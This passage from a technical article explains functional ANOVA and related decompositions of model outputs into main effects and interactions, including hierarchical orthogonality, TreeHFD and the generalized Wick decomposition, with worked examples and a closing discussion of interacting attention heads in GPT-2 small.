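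A similar calculation shows whether two inputs interact. We redraw both, hold any other inputs fixed, and compute f(x1, x2) − f(x1, x2′) − f(x1′, x2) + f(x1′, x2′). A quarter of the average square of this quantity is the total variance of all components that contain both inputs. For the running example, this is 0.24 / 4 = 0.06. According to Borgonovo and colleagues, a standard design estimates all first-order and total indices of n inputs with N(n + 2) model runs, where N is the sample size. With 10 inputs and a sample size of 1,000, that is 12,000 runs.

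Sobol' indices have no sign, so a reader who wants to know whether an input raises or lowers the output needs to look at the main effect itself.

### A different population changes the decomposition

Hoeffding's theorem guarantees one decomposition for each distribution of the inputs. Suppose symptom 2 occurs in 50% of patients instead of 60%, so that all four combinations are equally likely. The model is still x1x2, but its explanation at (1,1) changes:

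| | Means 0.5 and 0.6 | Means 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Main effect of x1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Main effect of x2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Interaction | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Output variance | 0.21 | 0.1875 |
| Variance share of x1 | 43% | 33% |
| Variance share of x2 | 29% | 33% |
| Variance share of the interaction | 29% | 33% |

Every number in the table changes, and x1 is no longer more important than x2. But the main effect of x2 still rises by 0.5 when x2 goes from 0 to 1, because this difference depends only on how common symptom 1 is.

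Functional ANOVA, the second column, is also a Fourier expansion when the inputs are independent and binary, with equal chances of 0 and 1 (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025, *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*). The coefficients that SPEX searches for are therefore a functional ANOVA of the model's output on masked text, where each word is independently present half the time.

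The changes can be much larger. Suppose a rule raises a flag only when ten independent symptoms are all present. If each symptom occurs in half of all patients, the ten main effects account for 1% of the variance. If each occurs in 90% of patients, the main effects account for 59%. Whether a model "relies mostly on interactions" therefore depends on the population as well as the model.

Changing the input distribution can even make a main effect vanish. Borgonovo and colleagues show this with a standard test function, sin(x1)(1 + b·x3⁴) + a·sin²(x2). When all inputs are uniform between −π and π, sin(x1) averages to zero, so x3 has no main effect and acts only through its interaction with x1. When all inputs are uniform between 0 and π, sin(x1) averages to 2/π, and x3 has a main effect of (2b/π)(x3⁴ − π⁴/5).

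Linear models have no interactions, but their explanations still depend on the population. In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, Herren and Hahn (2022) explain the output of −2x1 + 1.5x2 + 0.5x3 at the point (1,1,1). If the inputs are independent normals centered at 0, the three effects are −2, 1.5 and 0.5. If they are centered at (1,1,1) instead, all three effects are 0, because the point being explained is then the average case.

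This matters because the right distribution is often uncertain. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a count of nineteen distributions that researchers assigned to climate sensitivity within ten years. They also cite a case study in which uncertainty about the distribution changed which variables were most important in 22% of cases.

Changing the input distribution can change the size of a main effect without changing its direction. If raising x1 never lowers the output, whatever the other inputs are, then the main effect of x1, which averages over those inputs, never falls either. Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that every distribution gives the same direction for such a model. The function x1 + x2 + x1x2 from the first section doesn't meet this condition, and the slope of its main effect of x1 becomes negative when the mean of x2 drops below −1.

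### How well it works as an explanation

The main attraction of functional ANOVA is that it doesn't count anything twice. An interaction is uncorrelated with every function of only some of its inputs, so it contains nothing a simpler component could have captured. Readers can rank the components by variance and tell how much the omitted ones matter. Some additive models build the zero-mean condition into their fitted components for this reason.

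But single predictions can be hard to interpret. For a patient with neither symptom, the rule x1x2 outputs 0 and raises no flag, yet the decomposition splits this 0 into 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3. The interaction, the last term, is positive because the two main effects together subtract too much, not because the absent symptoms jointly raise the output. With a baseline of (0,0), all four terms would be zero for this patient.

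The second difficulty is computation, since each of the 2^d components requires averages over the population. Herren and Hahn describe a search, adapted from earlier work by Hooker, that starts with small groups and stops once the components found account for a chosen share of the variance. This saves work only if low-order components account for most of the variance. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for correlated inputs and reports that main effects and pairs were often enough to do so in its experiments. For the ten-symptom rule with equally likely values, however, components up to order 2 explain only 5% of the variance.

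The most serious limitation is the assumption that the inputs are independent. In the original running example, the symptoms are correlated, and 30% of patients have exactly one symptom. If we average as though the symptoms were independent, we treat these patients as half of the population.

Some of the combinations may not exist. Suppose a model receives a car's color as three columns for red, blue and white, exactly one of which is 1, and each color is equally common. Averaging over the columns independently produces a car with exactly one color only 44% of the time. The other 56% of the average comes from cars with no color or several colors, and the model's outputs for those cars affect the explanation of every real car.

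## Decompositions when inputs are correlated

The impossible cars came from averaging over the color columns as though they were independent. Two simple rules take correlation into account. The marginal rule draws all the absent inputs together from the population, so their values are consistent with each other. The conditional rule draws them together only from cases that share the known inputs, so their values are also consistent with the known ones. If the inputs are independent, both rules give the functional ANOVA. If they are correlated, the rules give different decompositions, and each loses some of functional ANOVA's attractive properties. A third approach, hierarchical orthogonality, starts from one of those properties, that an interaction should contain nothing a simpler component could capture.

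In the running example, 40% of patients have both symptoms, 10% only the first, 20% only the second and 30% neither. The model is x1x2. At (1,1), where the output is 1, the three approaches give:

| Rule | Constant | x1 | x2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.267 | −0.067 |
| Hierarchical orthogonality | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

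The constant is the average output in all three rows. Everything else differs, including the sign of the interaction.

### The marginal rule

The marginal rule sets v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_−T)], where X_−T holds a randomly chosen patient's values for the absent inputs. In the running example, v({1}) is 0.6, the share of patients with symptom 2; v({2}) is 0.5, the share with symptom 1; and v(∅) is 0.4. Inclusion–exclusion gives main effects of 0.2 and 0.1 and an interaction of 1 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.3. A graph of v({1}) against x1 is called a partial dependence plot.

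As with independent inputs, the result is an average of anchored decompositions over randomly drawn baselines. It therefore includes an interaction only if the function cannot be written without it, and it assigns nothing to an input the model does not use.

However, this decomposition does not fully separate the components. The interaction averages 0.17 among patients with symptom 2 and 0.25 among patients without it, so the interaction still contains part of the effect of x2.

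The rule also evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. Given a red car, it draws the blue and white columns from all cars, and two thirds of the resulting cars have two colors. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, warns that a model may be inaccurate where it had almost no training data. The explanation can then describe the real patterns poorly even if the model predicts well on real cases. Several common tools nevertheless use this rule. Gevaert and Saeys list KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data and measures the loss in accuracy.

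### The conditional rule

The conditional rule sets v(T) = E[f | X_T], the same formula as for independent inputs. This gives v({1}) = 0.8, and v({2}) = 0.667 because two thirds of patients with symptom 2 also have symptom 1. The main effects are 0.4 and 0.267, and the interaction is 1 − 0.8 − 0.667 + 0.4 = −0.067.

This rule uses only combinations that occur. But the negative interaction suggests that the two symptoms partly duplicate each other, even though the model raises the flag only if both are present.

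The rule can also produce components for an input that the model never uses. Let x1 and x2 be standard normal with correlation ρ, and let the model be f = x1. Knowing x2 alone, our best guess of the output is ρx2, so the decomposition is

x1 + ρx2 − ρx2

The second term is a main effect of x2. The third is the "interaction", although it depends only on x2 and just cancels the second. If x2 is an exact copy of x1, then ρ = 1 and the model x1 becomes x1 + x2 − x2, or equivalently x1 + x2 − x1. In an example from Bénard with six correlated inputs, two of which the function ignores, the conditional rule gives every group a nonzero component.

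The term ρx2 describes what we can infer about the output from x2. It is misleading only as a description of how the model computes that output. Researchers have long debated which of the two rules Shapley values should use.

### Hierarchical orthogonality

The third approach puts the condition on the components themselves. A component f_S must be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its inputs:

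E[f_S(X_S) · g(X_T)] = 0 for every T strictly inside S and every function g

For two inputs, this means that both main effects average to zero, and the interaction averages to zero within every group of patients with the same x1 and within every group with the same x2. The two main effects may be correlated, unlike in functional ANOVA for independent inputs.

We can solve the running example by hand. Among patients with symptom 1, the interaction must satisfy 0.4 · f_12(1,1) + 0.1 · f_12(1,0) = 0, and similar equations hold for the other three groups. Probability times interaction therefore has the same size k in all four cells, with alternating signs:

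f_12(1,1) = k/0.4, f_12(1,0) = −k/0.1, f_12(0,1) = −k/0.2, f_12(0,0) = k/0.3

Only the interaction contributes to f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), which equals 1 here. So k(1/0.4 + 1/0.1 + 1/0.2 + 1/0.3) = 1, which gives k = 0.048 and an interaction of 0.12 at (1,1). The main effects follow from differences between outputs, and the full decomposition is:

| (x1, x2) | Probability | f_∅ | f_1 | f_2 | f_12 | Output |
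|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.32 | −0.24 | −0.48 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.32 | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0 |
| (0,0) | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.32 | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0 |

The table explains the odd result of the conditional rule. Among patients with symptom 1, the average output of 0.8 consists of the constant, 0.4, the main effect of x1, 0.32, and 0.08 from the main effect of x2, because these patients usually have symptom 2 as well. The conditional rule assigns that 0.08 to x1 and also assigns 0.107 of x1's effect to x2. Its interaction has to subtract both amounts, which gives 0.12 − 0.08 − 0.107 = −0.067. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove that the conditional formula gives the hierarchically orthogonal components of every function only if the inputs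 are independent.

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011) remove the double counting for two inputs by alternating between them in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*. They subtract the conditional main effect of x1 from the output and average what remains given x2, which gives a new main effect of x2. They then subtract that effect from the output, average given x1, and repeat. In the running example, the main effect of x1 at (1,1) goes from 0.4 to 0.333, then 0.322, and approaches 0.32. The procedure converges unless one input is a function of the other.

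Correlation can also create unexpected main effects. For example, if f = x1x2 and the inputs are independent standard normals, the main effects are zero. If their correlation is 0.5 instead, each input has a main effect of 0.4(x² − 1), a U-shaped curve. This is because an extreme value of x1 usually comes with a value of x2 of the same sign, so the product tends to be large. The curve depends on both the model and the population, so it can't be derived from the formula x1x2 alone.

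### Variance shares that can be negative

Because main effects can be correlated, the output's variance is no longer the sum of the components' variances. Chastaing and colleagues add to each component's variance its covariances with the other components, then divide by the output's variance. In the running example, the variances are 0.1024, 0.0384 and 0.048, and the two main effects have a covariance of 0.0256. The shares are 53% for x1, 27% for x2 and 20% for the interaction. Putting conditional averages into the classical formula for Sobol' indices gives 67%, 44% and −11%.

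The new shares can be negative too. If x1 and x2 have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, then in the model x1 − 0.5x2 the share of x1 is 133% and the share of x2 is −33%. Il Idrissi and colleagues report the variance and covariance parts of each share separately, as structural and correlative contributions. For x1 in the running example, these are 43% and 11%.

With two inputs, shortening the explanation by dropping the interaction still leaves the best possible sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2. With three or more inputs, the interaction of x1 and x2 may be correlated with x3, in which case the main effects alone are not the best additive approximation.

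### Why the decomposition is unique

Suppose each input takes finitely many values and every combination occurs, a condition called full support. Suppose also that a model has two hierarchically orthogonal decompositions. Subtracting one from the other gives components g_S that are also hierarchically orthogonal and sum to zero.

If some g_S are not zero, choose one whose group S is not contained in the group of any other nonzero g. Now fix all inputs outside S at some values. Every other term then depends on only some of the inputs in S, so

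g_S(x_S) = a sum of functions of strict subsets of S

But g_S is uncorrelated with all such functions, and so with their sum, which is g_S itself. Its average square is therefore zero, so g_S is zero and the two decompositions are the same.

The proof requires full support at one step, where the inputs inside S vary freely while those outside S stay fixed. The same argument shows that the decomposition is minimal, meaning that if the model can be written without an interaction between x1 and x2, no component depends on both. Hierarchical orthogonality shares this property with the fixed baseline and the marginal rule.

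Proving that the decomposition exists and is unique is harder for continuous inputs. According to Ferrere and colleagues, the hierarchical orthogonality condition already appears in Stone's 1994 work on spline estimation, Huang made it explicit in 1998, and Hooker used it in 2007 as the constraint in an optimization problem that seeks the components that reproduce the model with the least squared error. Three sets of assumptions guarantee exactly one solution for every model whose output has finite variance.

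In Bénard's restatement, Stone and Hooker assume that each input has a lower and an upper limit, and that the inputs' joint density lies between two positive constants everywhere in the box formed by those limits. So no region of the box can be empty or almost empty.

Chastaing and colleagues allow unbounded inputs and inputs of mixed types. They require a constant M > 0 such that, however the inputs are split into two groups, the joint density is at least M times the product of the two groups' densities. For two inputs, this means that a fraction M of the population looks as though x1 and x2 were drawn independently. In the running example M is 0.5, because patients with only symptom 1 make up 10% of the population, half the 20% expected if the symptoms were independent.

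Il Idrissi and colleagues use two conditions, neither of which requires the inputs to have a density. First, anything that can be computed from group A alone and also from group B alone must be computable from the inputs the two groups share. This rules out one input being a copy of another. Second, a matrix with a row and a column for every group of inputs must be positive definite. Its diagonal entries are 1, and the entry for groups A and B is minus the largest correlation between a function of A and a function of B, after removing what their shared inputs explain. This condition limits how strong all these correlations can be together.

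The table compares these assumptions on three simple cases with two inputs:

| Assumptions | Two correlated normals | One of four combinations missing | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone and Hooker | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Chastaing and colleagues | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Il Idrissi and colleagues | Met | Met | Not met |

Correlated normal variables fail the test of Chastaing and colleagues because some extreme combinations are far rarer than they would be under independence, and no positive M is small enough for all of them. Three normal inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.5 already violate the matrix condition as well, yet Bénard writes out a hierarchically orthogonal decomposition for six normal inputs with the same pairwise correlations. All of these assumptions are sufficient but not necessary.

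### Components built from inverse probabilities

These theorems establish that the components exist but don't give a formula for them. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, by Ferrere and colleagues, gives one for inputs with finitely many categories. This formula generalizes the ±k/p pattern from the hand calculation.

They choose one category of each input as a reference, and build a function for every group of inputs and every choice of non-reference categories in it. The function is zero unless each input in the group has either its chosen category or its reference category. Otherwise it is 1 divided by the probability of the group's values, with a minus sign for each input at its reference. In the running example, with 1 as the reference category, there are four functions:

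| Function | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| x1 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | −0.16 |
| x2 | −1.67 | 2.5 | −1.67 | 2.5 | −0.096 |
| Pair | 2.5 | −10 | −5 | 3.33 | 0.048 |

Multiplying each function by its coefficient gives the components found above. Dividing by the probability makes the functions hierarchically orthogonal, because it cancels the probability that weights each term when we average a function over the population. Only the plus and minus signs remain, and they sum to zero over any one input of the group.

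The number of functions always equals the number of combinations of categories, so with full support the functions form a basis and every model has exactly one set of coefficients. Finding the coefficients requires solving a linear system with one equation per combination. Ferrere and colleagues computed the full decomposition, with Shapley values, in half a second for a dataset with 1,728 combinations and in 54 seconds for one with 12,960. Much larger systems are impractical to solve exactly.

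Their second paper, *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, extends the idea to continuous inputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves, replace the plus and minus signs. Apart from the constant one, each has as much area above zero as below. For a group S and one polynomial φ per input, the function is, up to a constant factor,

Π_{j in S} φ_j(x_j) / p_S(x_S)

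where p_S is the joint density of the inputs in S. The density cancels as before, and the polynomials integrate to zero.

With infinitely many functions, having one set of coefficients per model is not enough, because a tiny change in the model could still cause a huge change in the coefficients. Ferrere and colleagues prove that their functions form a Riesz basis, which excludes this. There are two positive constants, C_min and C_max, such that for any coefficients a

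C_min · Σa² ≤ E[(Σ a·ξ)²] ≤ C_max · Σa²

where ξ stands for the functions. The left inequality guarantees stability, since a function with a small average square must have small coefficients. The theorem uses the same assumption as Stone and Hooker, a density bounded above and away from zero. It describes the exact decomposition. In practice the densities and coefficients come from a sample, and Ferrere and colleagues leave the accuracy of those estimates to future work.

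### TreeHFD: estimating the components of tree ensembles

Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, estimates the decomposition for tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. It needs only a data sample, whereas an earlier algorithm by Lengerich and colleagues required the distribution of the inputs.

A decision tree splits the inputs at thresholds and outputs one number for each resulting region. For each tree, TreeHFD collects all the thresholds of each input and extends them across the whole input space to form a grid. It then uses least squares to fit components that are constant within each grid cell, penalizing both differences between their sum and the tree's output and violations of hierarchical orthogonality in the sample. Adding the solutions for all the trees gives the components of the ensemble.

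Computation grows linearly with the sample size but exponentially with tree depth, so the method suits boosted ensembles, which use shallow trees. Bénard proves that the estimates converge to each tree's exact components as the sample grows, provided the algorithm includes interactions up to the tree's depth, but by default it includes only pairwise interactions. Orthogonality is exact within a tree and approximate for the ensemble, with an error that depends on how much the density varies inside the grid cells.

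Bénard tested TreeHFD on the function sin(2πx1) + x1x2 + x3x4 with six normal inputs and pairwise correlations of 0.5. A boosted ensemble learned the function from 5,000 noisy examples. TreeHFD recovered the two interactions with a mean squared error of 0.04 each. TreeSHAP, a fast Shapley-based method for tree ensembles that can also output interactions, had errors of 0.35 and 0.27. Most of TreeSHAP's components were still closer to those of the hierarchically orthogonal decomposition than to those of the marginal or conditional one, which is surprising because TreeSHAP is not designed for hierarchical orthogonality.

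On nine public datasets, TreeHFD with main effects and pairwise interactions left between 0.1% and 3% of the variance unexplained. Where Bénard reports the largest correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects, it was at most 0.07 for TreeHFD and between 0.13 and 0.9 for TreeSHAP. In a model of California housing prices, TreeHFD's longitude curve has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area that hardly shows in TreeSHAP's curve.

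The uniqueness claim looks weaker in regions with zero density. Bénard argues that it still holds there because every leaf contains at least one data point, but the grid is finer than the leaves and can have empty cells. The algorithm fills each empty cell with a neighboring cell's value, a convention that doesn't follow from the orthogonality condition.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) uses TreeHFD to explain image classifiers. A vision-language model scores each image for concepts such as "beak", a boosted ensemble predicts the class from the scores, and TreeHFD splits the prediction among the concepts. The method then shifts every component so that it is zero when the concept's score is zero, and corrects the constant to match. After the shift, a concept that counts in favor of a class never has a negative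 value. This makes the numbers easier to read, but the components no longer have the zero average that the orthogonality condition requires.

### Exact copies and redundant columns

If x2 is always equal to x1, the uniqueness proof fails, because nobody can hold x2 fixed while x1 varies. For the model f = x1, with x1 averaging zero, every choice of λ gives a valid decomposition:

λx1 + (1 − λ)x2

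All of these decompositions are hierarchically orthogonal and have no interaction. Setting λ = 1 attributes the whole output to x1, and λ = 0 attributes it all to x2. Setting λ = −1 gives −x1 + 2x2, in which raising x1 appears to lower the output.

An algorithm has to choose one decomposition. For sparse data, Ferrere and colleagues go through their functions in a fixed order, from single inputs to larger groups, and skip any function that is a combination of earlier ones. They tested this on the model sign(x1 − x2 + 0.5x3), with x3 an exact copy of x2. The result contains components for x1, x2 and their interaction but none for x3, although x3 is in the formula. If x3 had come before x2, it would have received everything that went to x2.

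The color columns have a similar problem. Since exactly one of red, blue and white is 1, adding the same number to all three slopes has the same effect as adding it to the constant. The data therefore can't determine whether red raises the output or the other two colors lower it. Treating color as one input with three categories solves this. Ferrere and colleagues recommend it because separate columns lead to fictitious interactions between the colors.

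### One missing combination

Missing combinations don't always destroy uniqueness. Suppose no patient has symptom 1 without symptom 2, and the probabilities are 0.5 for (1,1), 0.2 for (0,1) and 0.3 for (0,0). The models x1x2 and x1 then agree on every patient. At (1,1) their decompositions are:

| Rule and model | Constant | x1 | x2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, x1x2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
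| Marginal, x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional, either model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.214 | −0.214 |
| Hierarchical orthogonality, either model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the only hierarchically orthogonal decomposition. Probability times the interaction's value must again have the same magnitude in all four cells. This product is zero in the empty cell, so it is zero everywhere, and there is no interaction. The main effects are also unique, because the constant, x1 and x2 are linearly independent on the three remaining cells. Il Idrissi and colleagues' theorem covers this case, even though the inputs don't have full support.

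Whether this explanation is good depends on its use. It is correct for every patient in this population, because symptom 1 alone determines their output. But the model x1x2 also depends on symptom 2, so a new patient with only symptom 1 would get a 0, not the 1 expected from the explanation. Only the marginal rule distinguishes the two models, because it evaluates them on combinations of symptoms that no patient in the population has.

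The example also contradicts Ferrere and colleagues' claim that their inverse-probability functions are hierarchically orthogonal for any distribution, including ones with missing combinations. On these three cells, the pair function is 1/p at (1,1) and (0,0) and −1/p at (0,1). Its average is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but it should be zero. Their proof sums over all combinations of the group's values, and here the fourth term is missing. The property holds for any group whose own combinations all occur, so it always holds for single inputs.

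With four functions and only three cells, infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce the model. Most of them give the pair function some weight and produce an "interaction" that violates the orthogonality condition. The components that meet the condition are still unique. Ferrere and colleagues' algorithm finds them here because it reaches the pair function last and skips it. In larger datasets, the algorithm may have to use functions for groups with missing combinations, and the components can then violate the condition.

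Such datasets are common. One on mushrooms has 22 inputs, whose values can be combined in about 10^14 ways, but only 8,124 rows. Ferrere and colleagues describe the choice among possible sets of functions as "an ill-posed problem with a huge number of solutions".

### Almost-copies

Even with full support, a unique decomposition can depend on very few cases. Let x1 and x2 each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let them differ in 1% of patients. The models x1 and −x1 + 2x2 then give the same output for the other 99%. Hierarchical orthogonality assigns each model exactly one decomposition, but raising x1 raises the output in the first model's decomposition and lowers it in the second's. The constant M of Chastaing and colleagues, which was 0.5 in the running example, is 0.02 here. Someone estimating the decomposition from 1,000 patients would have to determine the direction of x1's effect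 from about ten of them.

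## The generalized Wick decomposition for inputs and model parts

The average output in the running example is 0.4, but it would be 0.3 if the two symptoms were independent and each stayed as common as it is now. In *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023), MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris propose a decomposition that uses both averages. They developed it mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to measure interactions between a model's inputs or between its internal parts, such as attention heads.

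### Drawing inputs together or separately

The method removes an input by resampling it, that is, replacing its value with the value from a randomly chosen example in the data. To resample two inputs, we can take both values from the same example, which preserves their correlation, or from two different examples, which destroys it. We write E_1 f and E_2 f for the average output after resampling only x1 or only x2, E_12 f for the average after resampling both from the same example, and E_1|2 f for the average after resampling them from different examples.

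The generalized covariance is the difference between the last two:

K = E_12 f − E_1|2 f

For f = x1x2 this is the ordinary covariance of x1 and x2, which is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 in the running example. The average output of 0.4 is the sum of 0.3 from how common each symptom is and 0.1 from the symptoms' tendency to occur together. The generalized cumulant decomposition extends this split of the average to more inputs. With three inputs, it has one term for each of the five ways to draw them: all separately, all together, or one of the three pairs together with the third separate.

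The generalized Wick decomposition splits a single output instead. Its constant is E_12 f. The main effect of x1 is E_2 f − E_1|2 f, and the main effect of x2 is E_1 f − E_1|2 f. The interaction is whatever remains of the output:

f_12 = f − E_2 f − E_1 f + 2E_1|2 f − E_12 f

At (1,1), E_2 f is 0.6 and E_1 f is 0.5. The constant is 0.4, the main effects are 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the interaction is 1 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.1.

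### Comparison with the marginal rule

The marginal rule, which draws all absent inputs together, gives different numbers at the same point:

| Component | Marginal rule | Generalized Wick | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| x1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | K |
| x2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | K |
| Interaction | 0.3 | 0.1 | −2K |

The last column holds for every model with two inputs. If the inputs are independent, K is zero and both methods give the functional ANOVA.

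These differences center the components. Over the whole population, the marginal rule's main effects average −K each and its interaction averages 2K. Subtracting these averages gives the Wick components, so the two methods' plots of a main effect differ only by a vertical shift. With three or more inputs, main effects still differ only by a constant, but interactions can also differ by functions of single inputs.

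Centering has a drawback. The model always outputs 0 for patients without symptom 1. Under the marginal rule, the constant and the main effect of x1 already add up to that output, 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. In the Wick decomposition they add up to 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the other two components have to add up to −0.1.

### What makes it unique

The classical Wick product comes from quantum field theory and applies only to products of variables. Lukkarinen and Marcozzi (2015), in *Wick polynomials and time-evolution of cumulants*, recall that two conditions determine it once we set the Wick product of no variables to 1. Every other Wick product must average to zero, and its derivative with respect to each of its variables must be the Wick product of the remaining variables. The derivatives determine the product up to a constant, and the zero average determines the constant.

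MacLeod and colleagues define their version for arbitrary functions by recursion, setting the component of the largest group to the output minus all the other components. This produces exactly one decomposition for each model and population. But any recursion does that, and they don't list properties that only their decomposition has. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), by contrast, derives a unique account of interactions from stated assumptions.

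They prove that every interaction averages to zero over the population. They also give a derivative rule, but the printed version is wrong. It equates the derivative of a group's component of f with the same group's component of the derivative of f. For f = x1, the component x1 − E[x1] has slope 1, but the printed rule gives 0, because the derivative of f is a constant and constants have no main effect. The rule becomes correct if we also drop the differentiated input from the group, as in the classical case.

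With that correction, the classical uniqueness argument works for smooth functions too. For two inputs of any type, it comes down to two conditions:

1. Every component except the constant averages to zero over the population.
2. When x1 changes, its main effect changes by the average change in the output, with x2 drawn from the whole population. The same holds with x1 and x2 exchanged.

The second condition determines the shape of the main effects and the first determines their level, which leaves only one possible interaction. The marginal rule meets only the second condition, and hierarchical orthogonality meets only the first. In the running example, the main effect of x1 under hierarchical orthogonality rises by 0.64 instead of 0.6. Choosing the generalized Wick decomposition therefore requires a reason to want both conditions.

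The decomposition is minimal, so it includes only interactions that the function can't be written without. However, it doesn't fully separate interactions from main effects. In the running example, the interaction averages −0.03 among patients with symptom 2 and 0.05 among the others, so it contains a little of the effect of x2. The classical version has the same problem because, as Lukkarinen and Marcozzi point out, Wick polynomials are usually not orthogonal unless the variables are Gaussian.

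Separate draws also bring back the impossible cars with no color or several, and the model's outputs for those cars enter the explanation.

### Redundant words and unfamiliar sentences

In a post accompanying the paper, MacLeod and colleagues give two examples of what we miss by changing one input at a time. The first is a classifier that detects French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word barely changes the output, so every word seems unimportant, even though replacing all of them would change the answer. The second is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Changing the second bit from 0 to 1 raises the output if the first bit is 0 and lowers it if the first bit is 1. If the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the main effects are zero and the interaction is 0.5 when the output is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0.

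A two-word version of the French classifier shows how much the result depends on the data. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one word is French, and the two words of a real sentence are always in the same language. If 10% of sentences are French, the Wick interaction for a French sentence is −0.72, where the negative sign indicates that the words are redundant. If half of the sentences are French, the interaction is 0, even though the classifier is the same and the words are just as redundant. The marginal rule gives −0.9 and −0.5 in these two cases.

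The zero is useful for the purpose MacLeod and colleagues had in mind, which is detecting qualitatively new behavior. Suppose we have computed attributions on data that people checked carefully, and the model is then run on new data where the scores are slightly different. MacLeod and colleagues suggest that an interaction not seen before would be a sign of new behavior. In the half-French data, the interaction is 0 for every sentence that occurs and 0.5 for a sentence that mixes the languages, so the mixed sentence stands out. But the marginal rule separates them by the same amount, giving −0.5 for familiar sentences and 0 for mixed ones. The Wick decomposition is only more convenient because familiar sentences score 0. The post describes this use as a future direction and doesn't test it.

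### Attention heads and their backups

The same formulas apply to a model's internal parts. MacLeod and colleagues expand the network into a tree in which each path from input to output has its own copy of the input, so resampling one copy changes only what travels along that path. Path patching uses this to test whether a chosen set of paths is enough to explain a behavior, by feeding the other paths inputs from a different example and checking whether the average result changes. MacLeod and colleagues prove that the change equals the sum of all generalized cumulants that link a chosen path to one of the others. A change of zero can therefore also mean that several interactions cancel.

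Their main example of interacting parts comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes one type of sentence. In one such sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops just before the name of the person John gives a drink to. Wang and colleagues traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". When they knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They called the eight of these with the largest effect "backup name movers".

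MacLeod and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a large generalized covariance between name movers and backups, although the formula in their footnote has the wrong sign. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the interaction directly, but two groups have since done so with other formulas. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

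In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the output of individual backup heads with each head's output on a matching prompt with three unrelated names. This amounts to a fixed baseline for each prompt. They averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. Removing L10H2 this way reduced performance by 0.05 with the name movers intact and by 0.31 without them, as expected of a backup. Another head, L11H2, hurt the model by 0.36 with the name movers intact and helped by 0.24 without them. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect in both cases. Heads labeled "backup" therefore have quite different interactions with the name movers.

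The interactions between larger groups can be even bigger. In the same experiments, removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Removing all 144 lowered it by 3.68 instead of the 6.19 expected without interactions.

"Backup" also suggests that the heads switch on when something breaks, which Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They weakened a signal in steps and found that many later parts already oppose it in the intact model, and that this opposition shrinks in proportion to the signal. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit behaved this way. If so, the interaction is real, but the heads do not switch on in response to damage. Ahmad et al. also criticize resampling because the randomly chosen example determines how strongly each replacement changes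 the signal. An average over many examples, like those in the Wick formula, therefore mixes changes of different strengths.

Whatever the formula, measuring an interaction requires changing both parts at once, because the expression f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) includes f(1,1), the output with both changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examined 185 runs on three language models. In 171 of them, the mean-square signal from the interaction they looked for was more than ten times as large when they changed both parts together. Interactions can also be small. On one connection in the GPT-2 circuit, changing an earlier head while holding a name mover's own output fixed altered the name mover's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run.

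### The cost beyond pairs

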